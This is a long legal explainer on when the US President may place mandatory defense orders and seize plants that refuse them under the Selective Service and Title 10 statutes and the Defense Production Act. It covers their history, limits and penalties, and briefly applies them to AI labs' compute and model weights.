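# When the US government may seize a plant that refuses a mandatory defense order

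## Mandatory defense orders and the seizure of plants

The US government buys most of its military equipment through ordinary contracts, which suppliers are free to decline. For national defense, however, several federal statutes let the President place mandatory orders, which a company must accept and put ahead of its other work. This section covers what the government may do when a company refuses one.

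The government can prosecute a company that refuses a mandatory defense order, and in some cases it can ask a court to compel performance. Two statutes also give the President a rarer power, to take possession of the company's plant and have a government agency run it. One is section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, the law behind the military draft. It appears in the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, at 50 U.S.C. § 3816 (the Selective Service section). The other is 10 U.S.C. § 4882 (the Title 10 section), which is among the laws that govern the armed forces. The two sections differ most in when the President can use them. The Selective Service section applies in peace or war, while the Title 10 section applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent".

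### Possession and ownership

Both statutes let the President take "immediate possession" of the plant. Possession in this sense is temporary control and operation. The government decides what the plant makes and who gets it, while the owners still own the land and the machines. The best textual evidence for this reading is that both statutes describe the government's payment as rent, which is paid to use someone else's property rather than to buy it. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, the Selective Service section, requires "fair and just compensation" as "rental" for a plant the government has taken. The Code's *Industrial mobilization*, the Title 10 section, requires "a fair and just rental".

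A seizure from the Second World War gives some idea of how the government controls a seized plant. On April 13, 1944, President Roosevelt ordered the War Department to take over the plants of the Ken-Rad company, which made radio tubes and lamps in Kentucky and Indiana and employed about 5,000 people. Army Colonel Carroll Badeau took charge, and the government ran the plants with its own funds. A labor dispute prompted the seizure, not a refused order, but the kind of control was the same. The federal judge Swinford (1944), in *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau*, upheld the seizure and quoted the provision then in force, which required the government to return a plant as soon as practicable, and no later than sixty days after production had recovered. That deadline was part of a temporary wartime law. Neither of the current statutes sets a date for returning a plant, so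 an owner today would have to base the argument that possession is temporary on the words "possession" and "rental".

The two seizure statutes do not mention title to the plant. When Congress wanted the government to own the property it took, it said so expressly. A First World War act authorized the President, if he could not buy certain property, to take "immediate possession and title", and provided that title would pass to the United States at once.

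Possession also differs from three other things that people tend to lump together with it under the word "nationalization".

- Condemnation is the government's ordinary power to take property for public use and pay for it, usually through a court case and usually for good. It does not depend on anyone having refused an order.
- A fine punishes the company or its officers and leaves the plant in their hands. Both statutes carry criminal penalties alongside seizure, with prison terms of up to three years, and nothing in either text makes the government choose between prosecuting and seizing.
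- An equity stake makes the government a shareholder. It gets a share of the profits and perhaps votes, but the company's managers still run the company, and the company has normally agreed to the deal. Washington has taken an interest in this tool lately: the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would put limits on equity investments under the Defense Production Act, the main modern law on defense orders.

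### Where the two statutes came from

The Title 10 section has the longer history. It descends from section 120 of the *National Defense Act*, which became law on June 3, 1916, ten months before the United States entered the First World War. Section 120 applied in time of war or when war was imminent, and that limit remains in every later version. For decades the provision was section 80 of Title 50. A later edition of the U.S. Code describes that section as dealing with "procurement of war material and mobilization of industries" and refers readers to Title 10, where its successors now are.

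When Congress reorganized military law in 1956, it put the power to place mandatory orders and seize plants into Title 10 as near-identical provisions for the Army (§ 4501) and the Air Force (§ 9501). In November 1993 it repealed both and enacted a single provision, § 2538, under which the President acted through the Secretary of Defense. In October 1994 Congress replaced "Secretary of Defense" with "head of any department", so on its face the provision no longer limits the President to acting through the Secretary of Defense. A renumbering that took effect on January 1, 2022 made it § 4882. The same power therefore appears under four or five different citations, depending on the age of the source.

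The Selective Service section dates from September 1940, when France had fallen and the United States was rearming but still at peace. A power that applied only when war was under way or imminent was poorly suited to that situation. Section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act, the country's first peacetime draft law, let the President place mandatory orders and seize the plants of companies that refused them, with no requirement of war. In 1943 Congress extended section 9 to plants where a strike or other labor disturbance interrupted war production, and Roosevelt invoked this extension against Ken-Rad. The 1940 act expired in 1947. When Congress restored the draft on June 24, 1948, section 18 of the new act also restored the power to place mandatory orders and seize plants, but without the strike provision.

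Congress put a power over factories in a law about conscripting soldiers partly because of timing. The draft bill was the large mobilization bill before Congress in 1940, and the men it called up would need equipment. The other reason was fairness. A newspaper account from the day of signing, *Roosevelt to Sign Into Law Peacetime Draft (9-16-40)*, reprints the act's declaration that the obligations of military service "should be shared generally". That declaration concerns people, but members of Congress drew a parallel to manufacturers. They argued that if the government could order a young man into the Army, it was hard to explain to him why a manufacturer could refuse the Army's order for rifles.

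The President's authority to induct men ended on July 1, 1973, and nobody has been drafted since. If the section's power over industry was a companion to conscription, it may have lapsed at the same time.

Section 18 did not expire when inductions ended. The cutoff applied to inductions, and section 18 neither mentions them nor has an expiry date. On November 16, 1973, four and a half months after the cutoff, Congress amended the section so that an order worth more than $25 million must first go before the armed services committees for 60 days, during which either house may disapprove it. Congress would have had little reason to add this check if the power had already expired. It amended the section again in November 1990 to remove a reporting requirement about steel, and in January 1991 President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order delegating the power to place orders under it. American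 courts also do not treat a federal statute as repealed just because officials have not used it for a long time.

### The Defense Production Act and its missing title

Most mandatory defense orders today come instead under the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War. Three of its titles remain in force. Title III provides loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and other incentives for companies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and general provisions. Title I, the compulsory part, contains two powers.

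The priority power lets the government require a company to accept a defense contract and perform it ahead of other work. Agencies mostly use this power through a regulation called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. An order with a government rating under that system, called a rated order, takes precedence over unrated work and lower-rated orders, as the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains. The broader allocation power lets the President direct how materials, services and facilities are distributed across the economy.

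According to the Congressional Research Service, the President must make two findings to use any Title I authority: that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously dislocating the civilian market. The statute's text requires these findings only for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian marketplace, so an ordinary rated order to a single company would not need them. The House bill, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, declared disasters and public health emergencies.

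A company that refuses a rated order faces fairly modest penalties. Under section 103 of the DPA, a willful violation of Title I carries a maximum of one year in prison and a $10,000 fine, compared with three years and $50,000 under the Selective Service section. Under section 706, the government can also ask a federal court to order compliance. That is probably the more serious threat to a large company, since defying an injunction is contempt of court. The DPA does not currently let the government take over the plant.

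Title II of the Defense Production Act of 1950 once let the President requisition equipment, supplies, materials, and facilities for producing them. The President first had to determine that the defense need was immediate and that other means of getting the property on fair terms had run out. Unlike the two older statutes, Title II did not require a refused order. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII in 1953, letting Title II and the titles on wages and prices, labor disputes and consumer credit expire. President Eisenhower reassigned the remaining powers among his agencies that August. The National Archives' *Executive Order 10480* (1953) has parts on priorities, expanding production, labor supply and voluntary agreements with industry, but none on requisitioning.

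Congress has never restored Title II, so the government must use older statutes to seize a plant. If a company refuses a rated order under the DPA, the government can take it to court. Under the Selective Service section, the President may seize only the plant of a person who has refused or failed to fill an order placed under that section, and the government must tell the recipient which law it is using when it places the order. The Title 10 section reads most naturally the same way. A company's refusal of a DPA order would not by itself allow seizure under either section.

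The older statutes also have no renewal date. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that the DPA has had a sunset clause from the beginning, and Congress has at times let the act's main powers expire. The text printed in the Congressional Record (2026) sets the current deadline at December 11, 2026.

A third statute, Section 82 of Title 50, dates from the First World War and is still in the Code. An early edition of the section, the U.S. Code's *Procurement of ships and material during war*, includes the words "commandeering factories" in its heading. The section grants a wartime power over ships and war material. "Ship" includes any form of aircraft, and "war material" includes arms, ammunition, and the supplies and equipment that ships and airplanes need, along with what goes into producing them. For other goods, only the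 Selective Service and Title 10 sections authorize seizure when a plant refuses an order.

### Why the question now concerns AI

Congress wrote these laws with steel mills, mines and munitions works in mind, but the question now arises for AI labs, the companies that train and run the most capable AI models. The armed forces want to use these models, and the handful of companies that control the best of them sometimes set limits on use that the government does not accept, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. A lab's main assets are its compute, meaning its chips and data centers, and its model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model and that anyone with a copy can run on suitable hardware. A data center at least resembles a plant, since it has a building, machines and a power supply. It is harder to say whether a file of numbers is an "article"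 or a "product", or whether running a model for a customer counts as producing anything. The answers depend on exactly what each statute lets the President order.

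## Orders and seizure under the Selective Service Act

Under the Selective Service section, the government can seize a plant only after the President makes a finding, an agency places an order, and the company refuses the order or fails to fill it. Each step has its own conditions, so a company resisting seizure can look for a defect in any step.

### The finding and the goods

The President's finding is the easiest condition to meet. He has to determine that prompt delivery of certain goods is "in the interest of the national security". He does not have to declare an emergency, find that the goods are scarce, or show that the government first tried to buy them in the ordinary way. He also decides how much to order.

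The Act restricts the goods more tightly. They must be "articles or materials", a phrase that fits rifles and steel plate better than software. Congress must also have authorized their procurement "exclusively for the use of the armed forces", or for the use of the Atomic Energy Commission.

The word "exclusively" could limit either the purchase or the goods. The government would say it limits the purchase, and that reading is stronger. If Congress authorized the Army to buy trucks for the Army, the section would cover them even though farmers drive the same trucks. A company might argue instead that the goods themselves must be military, so that the section covers artillery shells but no product that civilians also buy. In the text of the U.S. Code, however, "exclusively" follows the verb "authorized" and modifies the use the goods are bought for. A later sentence of the same subsection,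 on small business, mentions "orders placed, exclusively for the use of the armed forces" or other designated agencies, where the word plainly describes orders. Even on the government's reading, a purchase that Congress authorized for the armed forces and a civilian department together would seem not to meet the condition.

The text of section 18 is less clear about how specific the authorization must be. Congress usually authorizes defense spending by broad category. *Public Law 93-155* (1973), the military authorization act that also amended section 18, barred spending on aircraft, missiles, naval vessels, tracked combat vehicles, "other weapons", and research and development unless Congress had specifically authorized the funds. The government would argue that authorization at this level covers whatever the armed forces buy with the money. A company could answer that section 18 requires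 Congress to have authorized the procurement of the particular articles ordered, and that a lump sum for research does not show that it did.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s and divided its functions between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an agency whose work later passed to the Department of Energy. The section therefore probably covers orders for the Energy Department's nuclear weapons program, but probably not orders for work the Atomic Energy Commission never did, such as home insulation.

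### Who can receive an order

The government may place an order with any person "operating a plant, mine, or other facility" capable of producing the goods. "Person" includes every form of business organization. A facility counts as capable if it is already producing or furnishing the goods, or if the President determines that it "can be readily converted" to doing so. A company that has never sold anything to the armed forces can therefore receive an order. The order goes to whoever operates the facility, even if someone else owns it.

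The head of any executive agency can place the order on the President's behalf, and an executive order of January 1991 delegates that task. Whoever places the order must tell the recipient that it is made under section 18. Congress did not require this notice to be in writing, although a careful agency would write it down to have proof. The notice matters because a company can safely turn down an ordinary offer to buy, but refusing a section 18 order is a felony. If an agency spent weeks negotiating a purchase and then announced that the company's last "no" had been a refusal under section 18, the company would have a strong argument that it had never received a section 18 order.

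The President must see that small businesses receive "a fair share" of the orders. To qualify, a business must be independently owned, have no more than 500 employees, and not be dominant in its industry. This requirement does not excuse a small firm from filling an order it does not want.

### The advisory board that no longer exists

As written, the section requires the President to consult the National Security Resources Board and receive its advice before he makes the finding or determines that a plant can be converted. The Board, which planned for mobilization from within the President's office, has not existed since 1953. A company might argue that the President can no longer meet this condition and has therefore lost the power.

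That argument is weak, because President Eisenhower abolished the duty to consult along with the Board. The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1953* (1953), which took effect on June 12 of that year, ended the Board in section 6. Section 5(a) ended the function of "being consulted by and furnishing advice to the President" under section 18 of the Act. An earlier plan had moved that function from the Board to its chairman. The chairman's other functions went to a new Office of Defense Mobilization. If Eisenhower had transferred the advisory function too, the President would today have to consult whoever inherited it.

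Eisenhower explained the change in the White House's *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan 3 of 1953* (1953), writing that its practical effect was to remove a statutory mandate that the President consult "another officer of the executive branch". That officer worked for the President, so a company lost little protection when the requirement ended. Congress has amended section 18 twice since then without restoring the consultation or assigning it to anyone else, and the old wording remains in the Code only because nobody has updated the text.

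### The $25 million limit

The section set no limit on the size of an order from 1948 until the 1973 act added the $25 million limit. The government may not place an order that requires larger payments until it has notified both Armed Services Committees in writing and sixty days of continuous session have passed without either house adopting a resolution of disapproval.

Section 807 of the 1973 act put the same figure and waiting period into three other laws. One lets the President make or amend defense contracts without regard to the usual contracting rules, another concerned loans under the Defense Production Act, and the third concerned advance payments to contractors. All four laws let the executive commit large sums on unusual terms, so the limit looks more like a general control on spending than a protection designed for companies that receive mandatory orders. Such a company can still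 rely on the limit, because Congress wrote that no order above it "shall be placed". An order that skips the procedure is therefore invalid, and refusing it should not allow the government to seize the plant.

Congress has never adjusted the $25 million figure for inflation. In 1973, that amount bought roughly what $180 million buys now. The U.S. Code's *National Defense Contracts* records that in December 2022 Congress raised the limit in the contracting law, which also came from section 807, to $150 million. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, now uses $150 million for that law, up from $35 million in an earlier edition. Neither the 2022 increase nor the updated regulation affects section 18.

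The $25 million limit is low for a buyer of computing power. AI companies measure rented computing in chip-hours (the use of one chip for one hour), and prices depend on the chip and the length of the contract. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, $25 million buys about 8.3 million chip-hours, enough to run about 5,800 chips continuously for 60 days, or 100,000 chips for three and a half days. At $2 it buys 12.5 million chip-hours, and at $6 about 4.2 million. An agency could run a trained model for many users on that amount, but it could not take over a large company's main data centers for long without going to Congress.

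The government could try to avoid the limit by splitting a large order into several smaller ones. The limit applies to each order, and nothing in section 18 adds together the orders that one company receives. The government could argue that Congress would have banned splitting here if it had meant to, since a separate statute on small military purchases bars officials from dividing a purchase just to stay under a threshold. A company would answer that five $24 million orders for parts of one job, placed on the same day, are a single order in any ordinary sense, and that the 1973 amendment would be pointless if an agency could avoid it by splitting orders. A court would probably look at whether each order made sense by itself. Separate orders for different goods, or for needs that arose months apart, would be much safer for the government than one requirement divided into equal parts.

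An order without an agreed price raises a different problem. The government may demand delivery first and settle the price later, as the grounds of default below show, so an agency might value an order at $20 million that turns out to be worth $40 million. The section does not provide for this case. The phrase "requires payments" suggests that the amount actually owed should control, but the company might not learn that amount until long after it had to decide whether to comply.

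### Counting the sixty days

The sixty-day count starts the day after the notice and includes weekends, but it leaves out days when either house is away on an adjournment of more than three days to a fixed date. An adjournment sine die, meaning one with no date for return, breaks the continuity of the session. Since the section requires sixty days of *continuous* session, the natural reading is that the count then goes back to zero.

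This makes December a bad month for the government to send its notice. Suppose it did so on Tuesday, December 15, 2026, four days after the Defense Production Act is currently set to expire. That Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027, when the terms of the House and a third of the Senate expire. The table assumes that both houses stay formally in session through the New Year, that the government sends a fresh notice to the new Congress, and that both houses take one formal recess in February. The recess dates do not come from a published calendar.

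| Date | Event | Days counted |
|---|---|---|
| Tue., Dec. 15, 2026 | Government notifies both committees | 0 |
| Wed., Dec. 16 | Count begins | 1 |
| Sat., Jan. 2, 2027 | Last full day of the old Congress | 18 |
| Sun., Jan. 3 | Old Congress ends | Back to 0 |
| Mon., Jan. 4 | Government sends a new notice | 0 |
| Tue., Jan. 5 | Count begins again | 1 |
| Fri., Feb. 12 | Both houses adjourn until Feb. 22 | 39 |
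| Mon., Feb. 22 | Both houses return | 40 |
| Sun., Mar. 14 | Waiting period ends | 60 |
| Mon., Mar. 15 | Government may place the order | |

On these assumptions, the company has 90 days from the first notice, and the sixtieth day comes no sooner with the December notice than with one sent on January 4. Without the February recess, the sixtieth day would be March 5. The houses often avoid a formal recess by holding very short sessions every few days, with hardly anyone present. No adjournment then lasts more than three days, so the count keeps running.

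The government might argue that its December notice is still valid, which would save a little time. The section requires sixty continuous days "following the date" of the notice, and sixty days in the new Congress do follow December 15. If the new Congress met on January 3, that reading would allow an order on March 4. The argument is risky because the committees of the new House would never have received a notice. Some other laws treat an old notice as sent again when a new Congress meets, but section 18 has no such rule.

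The count can also restart for a notice given late in the first year of a Congress, because under section 18 any adjournment sine die breaks it, including one between the two annual sessions of the same Congress. In 1991, Congress changed the contracting law so that only the adjournment at the end of a Congress restarts the count under that law, but it did not change section 18.

### What *INS v. Chadha* leaves of the limit

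Part of the 1973 limit is unconstitutional. It lets either house of Congress block an order by its own resolution, which is a legislative veto, and the Supreme Court ruled out legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In that case, an immigration judge had suspended Jagdish Chadha's deportation, and the House of Representatives overturned the suspension with a resolution of its own. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights in this way only by passing a bill through both houses and sending it to the President to sign or veto.

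A resolution of one house therefore cannot stop a section 18 order. It is less clear whether the notice and the sixty-day period still apply. That depends on what courts call severability. When one part of a law is invalid, the rest survives if it can still operate as a law, unless it is evident that Congress would not have enacted it without the invalid part.

*Chadha* itself supports keeping the notice and the wait. The immigration law in that case also required the executive to report to Congress and wait, and the Court left that requirement in place. The Court observed that, without the veto, the procedure resembled the "report and wait" rules it had approved in 1941. Congress can use the waiting period to pass a law against the proposed action. The Court took the same view in *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* (1987), which concerned job protections for airline workers after deregulation.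 It struck out the veto over the Labor Department's regulations and kept the protections. The act also contained a separate 30-day wait, which the Court considered a reason to sever the veto because Congress would still have a chance to respond.

The government could also argue that the sixty-day wait should no longer apply. On this argument, Congress created the wait only to give each house time to vote on a resolution, so once such a resolution has no legal force, the wait serves no purpose and merely delays urgent military supplies. Congress's changes to the contracting law offer some support. In November 1990, it deleted that law's veto and sixty-day wait together and kept only the notice, which suggests that it saw the wait and the veto as linked.

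Five months later, however, Congress restored the sixty-day wait without the veto and made the change effective as of November 1990. This is the best available evidence against the government's argument. It shows that, for another limit created in the same section of the same act, Congress wanted the wait even though neither house could veto anything. Later amendments are an imperfect guide to what members intended in 1973, and this one concerned a different law. Still, the government would have to explain why Congress would want the wait before a voluntary contract but not before a compulsory order.

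A company could also argue that without the congressional veto the government may not place orders above $25 million at all. *Alaska Airlines* gives this argument some support. The Court said there that some powers may be "so controversial or so broad" that Congress would not have granted them without strong oversight. The power to compel a company to produce, and to take its plants if it does not, fits that description better than a regulation about rehiring pilots. The company could also point to Congress's distrust of the President in 1973. The same act cut off money for American military involvement in hostilities in Indochina, and Congress had passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto nine days earlier. The company would say that such a Congress would have preferred a flat cap to letting the President exceed the cap with no congressional veto.

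The company's difficulty is that Congress granted the power in 1948 without a veto and added one only in 1973. If a court struck down the whole 1973 amendment, the 1948 text would probably apply again, with no ceiling on orders, which the company would not want. Neither section 18 nor section 807 has a severability clause, but the Court held in *Alaska Airlines* that the absence of such a clause creates no presumption against severing.

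Lower-court decisions also favor removing only the veto. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), courts since *Alaska Airlines* have generally severed legislative vetoes and kept the rest of the statute. A Justice Department brief describes a challenge to the federal Pay Act in which a district court severed the veto because the challengers had not shown that Congress would have rejected the pay provisions without it. The waiting period itself poses little constitutional risk. Judges have questioned delays that Congress or its agents can choose to trigger in a particular case, but under section 18 the executive's own notice starts the waiting period, which runs the same way for every order.

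Most likely, an order above $25 million still needs written notice and a sixty-day wait, after which the President can proceed even if either house objects. To stop him, Congress would have to pass a law, which would need two-thirds of both houses if he vetoed it. The wait still helps a company by giving it about two months' warning and time to lobby. The committees that receive the notice also have great influence over the Pentagon's budget, and the Congressional Research Service notes that agencies sometimes respect legislative vetoes that no court would enforce because they need the goodwill of Congress for future funding.

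*Chadha* also raised doubts about whether the National Security Resources Board had been validly abolished. Eisenhower's plan to abolish the board took effect under a reorganization law that had its own legislative veto, so a company might claim that the plan was invalid and the duty to consult the board still exists. Congress removed the basis for that claim in 1984 by ratifying all reorganization plans already in effect.

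### Default

A company that receives a valid order has two duties. It must give the order whatever precedence the President prescribes over its other orders, including earlier ones and those from other government agencies. It must also fill the order within the time the President sets, "or as soon thereafter as possible". The President may take possession if the company "refuses or fails" in any of four respects:

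1. It does not give the order the required precedence.
2. It does not fill the order on time, or as soon afterward as the President determines to be possible.
3. It does not produce the kind or quality of goods ordered.
4. It does not furnish the goods at the negotiated price or, if the two sides cannot agree, at a price to be determined later.

The section covers failure as well as refusal, so the government does not have to prove that a manufacturer defied an order. A manufacturer that accepts an order and works around the clock to fill it, but still produces defective radios, has failed to produce the quality ordered. Under the section's wording alone, the President could take its plant. He would have little reason to do so if the company's managers were best able to fix the problem, but the statute leaves that judgment to him.

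The company's basic duty is to deliver as soon "as possible", and Congress did not say who judges what is possible. In the second ground for seizure, Congress added "as determined by the President". If a company says that the machines it needs will not arrive before June and the President says that delivery in March was feasible, his determination governs whether he may seize the plant. The added words do not apply in a criminal trial of the company's officers, where the prosecution would have to prove to a jury that they could have delivered earlier.

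The fourth ground stops a company from holding out for more money, the most natural way to resist an order. A company that thinks the government's offer is too low must deliver anyway and claim fair and just compensation afterward. The section does not treat other contract terms the same way. If a company offers the goods at an acceptable price but insists on restricting how the armed forces use them, the government would argue that the company has refused to furnish what was ordered, and the company would argue that it has refused only a term that the section gives the President no power to impose.

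### Possession and operation

The section does not require a hearing or a court order before the President takes possession. He does not have to use this power and could negotiate or buy from someone else instead.

The literal text lets the President seize more than the facility that could have filled the order. Congress authorized possession of "any plant, mine, or other facility" of the company in default, so if a company with five plants refuses an order that only one of them could have filled, the text covers all five. The government may then operate a seized plant to produce "such articles or materials as may be required by the Government". The government would read this as permission to make whatever it needs. A company would read "such articles or materials" as the goods in the order, since the phrase has that meaning everywhere else in the subsection. The company's reading would also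 limit seizure to plants that can make those goods, because the purpose of seizure would be to get what the government ordered.

This breadth weakens the $25 million limit considerably, because the limit applies to the size of the order and no similar limit applies to the seizure. An agency could place a $20 million order without telling Congress, wait for the company to refuse, and seize a plant worth billions. The rent that the government would owe for the plant is not a payment under the order, so even rent far above $25 million would not trigger the sixty-day wait. The company could argue that the small order was a pretext. That argument would be reasonable given the purpose of the 1973 amendment, but it would have little support in the text.

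The President may operate the plant "through any Government agency", a term that includes independent agencies and government-owned corporations as well as the military departments. Congress did not require the operating agency to have placed the order or to have experience in the industry.

State and federal laws on "health, safety, security, or employment standards" continue to protect the employees of a seized plant. The section places duties on the company that received the order, but it does not prevent employees from resigning after a seizure. This is a serious practical limit where a plant depends on a few people who are hard to replace.

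### Criminal penalties

A company or officer who "willfully fails or refuses" to give a mandatory order precedence and deliver what it requires commits a felony. The section sets a maximum fine of $50,000, but the general federal sentencing law allows up to $250,000 for an individual convicted of a felony and $500,000 for an organization.

The government can seize a plant without showing that the company acted "willfully", but it must show this to convict anyone of the crime. An honest failure to meet a deadline can therefore lead to a temporary seizure, but should not send anyone to prison. An executive who reads the notice and tells the agency that the company will not comply is in much greater danger of conviction. It might help him to say that his lawyers had advised him the order was invalid, depending on how the court interpreted "willfully", which often, though not always, requires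 proof that the defendant knew he was breaking the law. If the order really was invalid, for example because it exceeded $25 million and Congress had received no notice, he would have had no duty to comply.

### The separate rule for steel

Subsection (h) gives the President a different power, which applies only to steel. Acting through the Secretary of Defense, he can require all US steel producers to set aside the same percentage of their output for private manufacturers that have orders for steel the armed forces require. This would help a tank builder that could not get enough armor plate, without the government buying any steel itself. Producers must put this requirement ahead of contracts they have already signed.

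The steel provision lacks several of the protections in the rest of the section. The $25 million limit and the sixty-day wait apply only to orders under subsection (a), so the President can impose a steel requirement of any size immediately. The employment protections and the promise of rent cover only plants seized under subsection (c), so the owner of a seized steel plant would have to base a claim for payment on the Fifth Amendment. The penalty is also harsher as written, with prison "and" a fine where the general rule has "or", and without the word "willfully". Steel producers are better off in one respect, because the government may seize their plants only for refusing to comply, not for an honest failure.

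Until Congress abolished the steel report in 1990, it was due every six months whenever more than 10 percent of national output was set aside in this way.

The steel rule also helps show the limits of the general power. Congress wrote a separate subsection to let the President direct an industry's output to other private companies, and it covers only steel. A President could not use that subsection, (h), to make chipmakers reserve part of their production for a favored defense contractor. Under subsection (a), the government would have to order the chips itself, for the armed forces' own use, and any order above $25 million would have to wait out the sixty days.

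## Orders and seizure in war or when war is imminent

In time of war or when war is imminent, the Title 10 section lets the President, without first telling Congress or waiting sixty days, place an order of any size, including one over $25 million, and take over the plant of a company that refuses it. Because the power is so broad once it applies, a company resisting it would probably first argue that the country is neither at war nor about to be.

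### The order

The President can order "necessary products or materials" from any person or "organized manufacturing industry". The goods must be of a type that the recipient usually produces or could produce. Under the Selective Service section, Congress must have authorized the purchase for the armed forces, but Title 10 of the U.S. Code has no such condition. Congress did not state what the goods must be necessary for. Since the power exists only when the country is at war or war is imminent, a company could argue that "necessary" means necessary for that war, which would rule out an order for office furniture during a naval campaign. But a war effort also requires many goods that soldiers don't use themselves, such as railway cars and generators.

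The phrase "organized manufacturing industry", which dates from 1916, suggests that the government could address one order to a whole industry, but Congress never explained how the firms would divide the work. In practice, an agency would almost certainly order from named companies. Unlike the Selective Service section, this statute does not require the agency to tell them which law it is using, but the agency would be wise to do so.

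The President places the order through "the head of any department", a phrase that replaced "Secretary of Defense" in 1994. The 1916 act had used the same phrase for placing orders, so Congress may have been correcting a narrowing it had made by accident in 1993. The change lets the Secretary of Energy or Commerce place an order, judge whether a plant is convertible, set the price and run the seized plant. "Department" probably does not cover independent agencies such as NASA, which can place orders under the Selective Service section.

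### The duty to comply and the three refusals

A company that receives an order must comply with it and put it ahead of all orders "not placed under that subsection", including private contracts, ordinary government contracts and rated orders under the Defense Production Act. This precedence is automatic, whereas under the Selective Service section the President prescribes how much precedence an order gets. Congress did not rank Title 10 orders against each other, so if the Army and the Energy Department wanted the same production line, the President would have to choose between them.

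The President may seize a plant if its owner or operator refuses to do any of the following:

1. Give the order precedence.
2. Manufacture the kind, quantity or quality of arms, ammunition, parts or necessary supplies that the department ordered.
3. Furnish them at a reasonable price, which the head of the department determines.

The department can therefore set the price without negotiating. As under the Selective Service section, a company that considers the price too low has to deliver first and claim compensation afterward.

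Congress wrote "refuses" here but "refuses or fails" in the Selective Service section. A manufacturer that accepts an order and gives it priority, but still delivers late or produces faulty shells, has not refused anything, so the government should not be able to take its plant. A court might still infer a refusal if a company accepted an order and then made no serious effort to fill it.

### Possession, manufacture and penalty

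The government can seize any "plant" that is equipped to make arms, ammunition or necessary supplies for the armed forces, or that the head of the department thinks could readily be converted to making them. This power is narrower in one respect than the power to order, because the government can order copper from a mining company as a material, but a mine is not obviously a plant equipped to manufacture anything. The Selective Service section covers a "plant, mine, or other facility". That difference in wording would help a mining company argue that the government could prosecute it but not seize the mine.

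The test also depends on what the plant can make, regardless of what the government ordered. Suppose that in wartime the Department of Health and Human Services ordered vaccines for civilians, and the manufacturer refused to give the order precedence. The plant could also make vaccines for soldiers, so the government could seize it for that refusal, even though the vaccines ordered were not for the armed forces.

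Congress repeated the words "in time of war or when war is imminent" in the seizure provision, so war must be under way or imminent both when the government places the order and when it takes the plant. If the danger passed in between, the company could still be prosecuted for its refusal, but the government could no longer seize the plant.

After seizing a plant, the government may manufacture "products that are needed in time of war or when war is imminent" and need not make the goods it originally ordered. The words "in time of war or when war is imminent" could describe the kind of product or the period of manufacture. In the 1916 act they described the period, which supports an owner who wants the plant back when the war ends. The government could reply that the current wording describes the products, and that armies must also restock after the fighting stops.

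Anyone who "fails to comply" with the section faces up to three years in prison and a fine under the general sentencing law. Congress did not include the word "willfully", so on the literal text the government can prosecute an honest failure, even though it can seize a plant only after a refusal. This is the reverse of the Selective Service section. Courts usually presume that Congress meant serious crimes to require some guilty knowledge, so an executive who tried hard and missed a deadline would have a good defense.

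### Lists of plants

A department can run a seized factory more easily if it already knows what the factory can make. Even in peacetime, § 4883 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10* lets the Secretary of Defense prepare two lists of plants. The first may include every privately owned plant in the United States and its territories that is equipped to make arms or ammunition for the armed forces, and he may "obtain complete information" about each plant's products, equipment and capacity. The second may cover plants that could readily become ammunition factories and are large enough to be worth converting, and he may prepare a conversion plan for each.

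Section 4883, which provides for lists of plants, has limited effect. Congress set no penalty for a company that withholds information. The lists cover only arms and ammunition, so they would not include a maker of uniforms or radios, although the government could seize its plant under § 4882. The 1994 change did not give other departments the power to keep lists. The government can seize a plant whether or not it is listed.

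Section 4884 lets the President appoint a nonpartisan board to coordinate orders, seizures and lists, but does not require him to. The absence of a board therefore does not help a company contest an order or seizure.

### Whether undeclared fighting counts as "time of war"

Congress has not formally declared war since the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), and has instead passed authorizations for the use of military force. If "time of war" meant only declared war, that condition for seizure would not have been met for decades.

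Congress did not specify a declared war in § 4882, although it did in other laws. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows fifteen days of surveillance without a court order after "a declaration of war by the Congress". The Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets the President detain and remove citizens of a hostile nation, refers to "declared war". The Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force* lists the seizure of plants among the powers that a declaration activates automatically. According to the report, an authorization for the use of force does not activate those powers by itself, but some of them can take effect if a state of war develops in fact. The President can activate many other standby powers by proclaiming a national emergency, but § 4882 does not mention emergencies.

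The courts have not settled on one meaning of "war", mostly because they read the word differently in different laws. *Bas v. Tingy* (1800) arose from the undeclared naval war with France. An American captain had recaptured a merchant ship from the French, and his reward depended on whether he had taken it from "the enemy". The Supreme Court held that he had. Justice Washington wrote that any fight between two nations under their governments' authority was a public war, even if it was limited and undeclared. Yet the Court of Claims later found that the same fighting had not been the kind of war that cancels treaties and suspends private contracts.

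Military courts divided in a similar way. The Court of Military Appeals treated Korea, and later Vietnam, as a "time of war" when the defendants were soldiers. But in *United States v. Averette* (1970), after the Army had court-martialed a contractor's civilian employee in Vietnam, the same court held that the phrase meant a war declared by Congress. A civilian court gave a similarly narrow reading to a law that extended the time for prosecuting certain crimes "when the United States is at war", holding that the 1991 Gulf War did not qualify, although Congress had authorized it. In 2008 Congress extended that law to conflicts in which it has authorized force, but it has not made the same change to § 4882.

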